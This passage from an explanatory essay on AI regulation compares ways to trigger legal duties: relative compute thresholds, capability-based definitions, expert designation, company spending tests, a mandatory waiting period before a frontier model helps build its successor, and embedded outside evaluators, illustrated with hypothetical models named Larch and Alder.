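number of models ≈ 0.9 / (*s* × *a*)

With *s* at 0.16, the assumed median, and *a* at about 0.39, the formula gives a count of 14. It doesn't include total compute, so growth in compute can't change the count. If spending became more concentrated in one giant training run, the count would fall. The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11.

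A relative threshold also rises over time, even as the compute needed for a given dangerous ability falls. Suppose the largest run takes 10^27 FLOP, the threshold is a tenth of that, and a dangerous ability also needs 10^26 FLOP. A year later, the largest run might be 4.5 times bigger, which would raise the threshold to 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, while the ability would need only 3.3 × 10^25. A model could then have the ability with about one-fourteenth of the compute needed to reach the threshold.

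If one company trained an enormous model, the rule would stop covering smaller companies even though their own models had not changed. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest training run, which a company might keep secret if it used the model only internally.

Basing the comparison on capability avoids some of these problems. Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems as general-purpose ones whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. A very efficient model would count, however little compute it used. But a model that could help someone build a weapon would leave the category once it was more than a year behind, even though it would be just as helpful as before. The definition therefore suits Brundage and colleagues' purpose, deciding which companies need the most thorough audits, better than it would suit a rule against spreading a particular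 ability.

### Letting experts choose

An expert body can respond to facts that no formula includes. For example, if new methods made a small model as capable as the leading models, the EU's scientific panel could alert the Commission, which could designate that model without changing the threshold for other models.

The experts first have to learn that the model exists. If it is below the compute threshold, they will often learn of it only after release, when outsiders can test it. Designation then comes later than it would under a compute trigger, and if anyone can download the model, the developer can't take it back. The experts could act earlier if developers had to report smaller training runs, but that would require a second, lower compute threshold.

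Designation also gives officials power over particular companies, which they could use to reward friends or punish critics. Anthropic's framework lists possible restraints on the agency that would enforce its rules. The agency would have to treat equally capable models alike and ignore anything unrelated to their risks. Developers could challenge its decisions through an expedited court process. The same restraints would suit a designating body, but a developer could still sue to delay its duties unless they applied during the case.

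### Rules for companies instead of models

A rule can also cover everything a large developer does, whichever models it trains. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the largest developers as companies, with a trigger such as their yearly spending on AI research. Anthropic suggested something similar in July 2025, with cut-offs that PPC Land reports were on the order of $100 million in annual revenue, or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The 2026 framework raised the revenue figure and added the compute test.

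A company-based trigger would apply before Larch was released or even planned, which would solve much of the problem of internal use. The boundary between training runs would also matter far less, and a developer could not escape the trigger by training very capable models with little compute.

Research spending is a better measure than revenue for this purpose. Suppose a new laboratory raises $3 billion, spends $1.2 billion a year on research and sells nothing. It meets Anthropic's spending test, but California would not classify it as a "large" developer because it has no revenue. California also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales took off in February would not become large until the following January.

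A spending trigger can miss dangerous models made by small companies. If the compute needed for an ability falls from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in about 25 months, a company with a few dozen employees could soon afford to copy what only the leaders can do now. The trigger would never have covered Alder's maker. It also catches companies that spend heavily on harmless AI, such as a carmaker developing self-driving software, and these companies might reclassify some of their research as maintenance to avoid it. Combining the spending test with a compute test, as Anthropic now does, exempts many of the harmless companies, but the compute threshold still becomes outdated as the compute needed for a given ability falls.

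### A waiting period before AI helps build its successor

Another approach attaches a duty to a point in every advanced model's development, instead of choosing a threshold of danger. In November 2026, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A developer would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help make the next one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards these principles. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90.

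Suppose a company needs *c* days to build each new model with the help of the previous one, and has to wait *w* days before that help can begin. If it makes no progress while it waits, it can build 365 / (*c* + *w*) models a year.

| Time to build each model | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 a year | 2.7 a year | 1.9 a year |
| 20 days | 18 a year | 11 a year | 3.8 a year |

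The 14-day wait slows the first company by about 10%, and one that works six times as fast by about 40%. The effect is strongest when AI is improving fastest, and nobody has to predict which ability will be dangerous or update a number each year. A 75-day wait would limit a company to about five generations a year, however fast its AI worked.

These figures overstate the slowdown, because the company's staff and older models would keep working during the wait. The rule also needs to define a new model. Developers can improve a model a little every week, and Larch's maker could claim that each version was only an update. "Helping to build" the next model is hard to define too, since it might include an engineer asking Larch to fix a small bug. A regulator would have trouble checking any of this from outside. While only Anthropic waits, its competitors can use their new models immediately,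 which may be why it chose 14 days instead of 60.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei also wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. As Constantin describes the plan, they would have desks, badges, laptops and permissions close to those of internal risk staff, and would be free to publish what they find. Anthropic has committed to this and begun working with such evaluators.

Embedded evaluators could see a model during training and internal use, so they could start work without waiting for a release or a threshold. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. An evaluator working inside the company would be well placed to notice when that happened,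 even between formal reviews.

Evaluators would also reduce a company's control over the evidence. Brittney Ball (2026) quotes Dario Amodei in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* as admitting that, although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". But outsiders who work in a company every day may come to share its assumptions, and they may hesitate to criticise it for fear of losing access. Permission to publish also has limits. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

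Having an evaluator doesn't create a trigger, either. An evaluator who discovers in September that Larch can help make a weapon can tell the company and perhaps the public. But unless the law specifies what must happen next, the company's managers will decide whether Larch still goes on sale in November.
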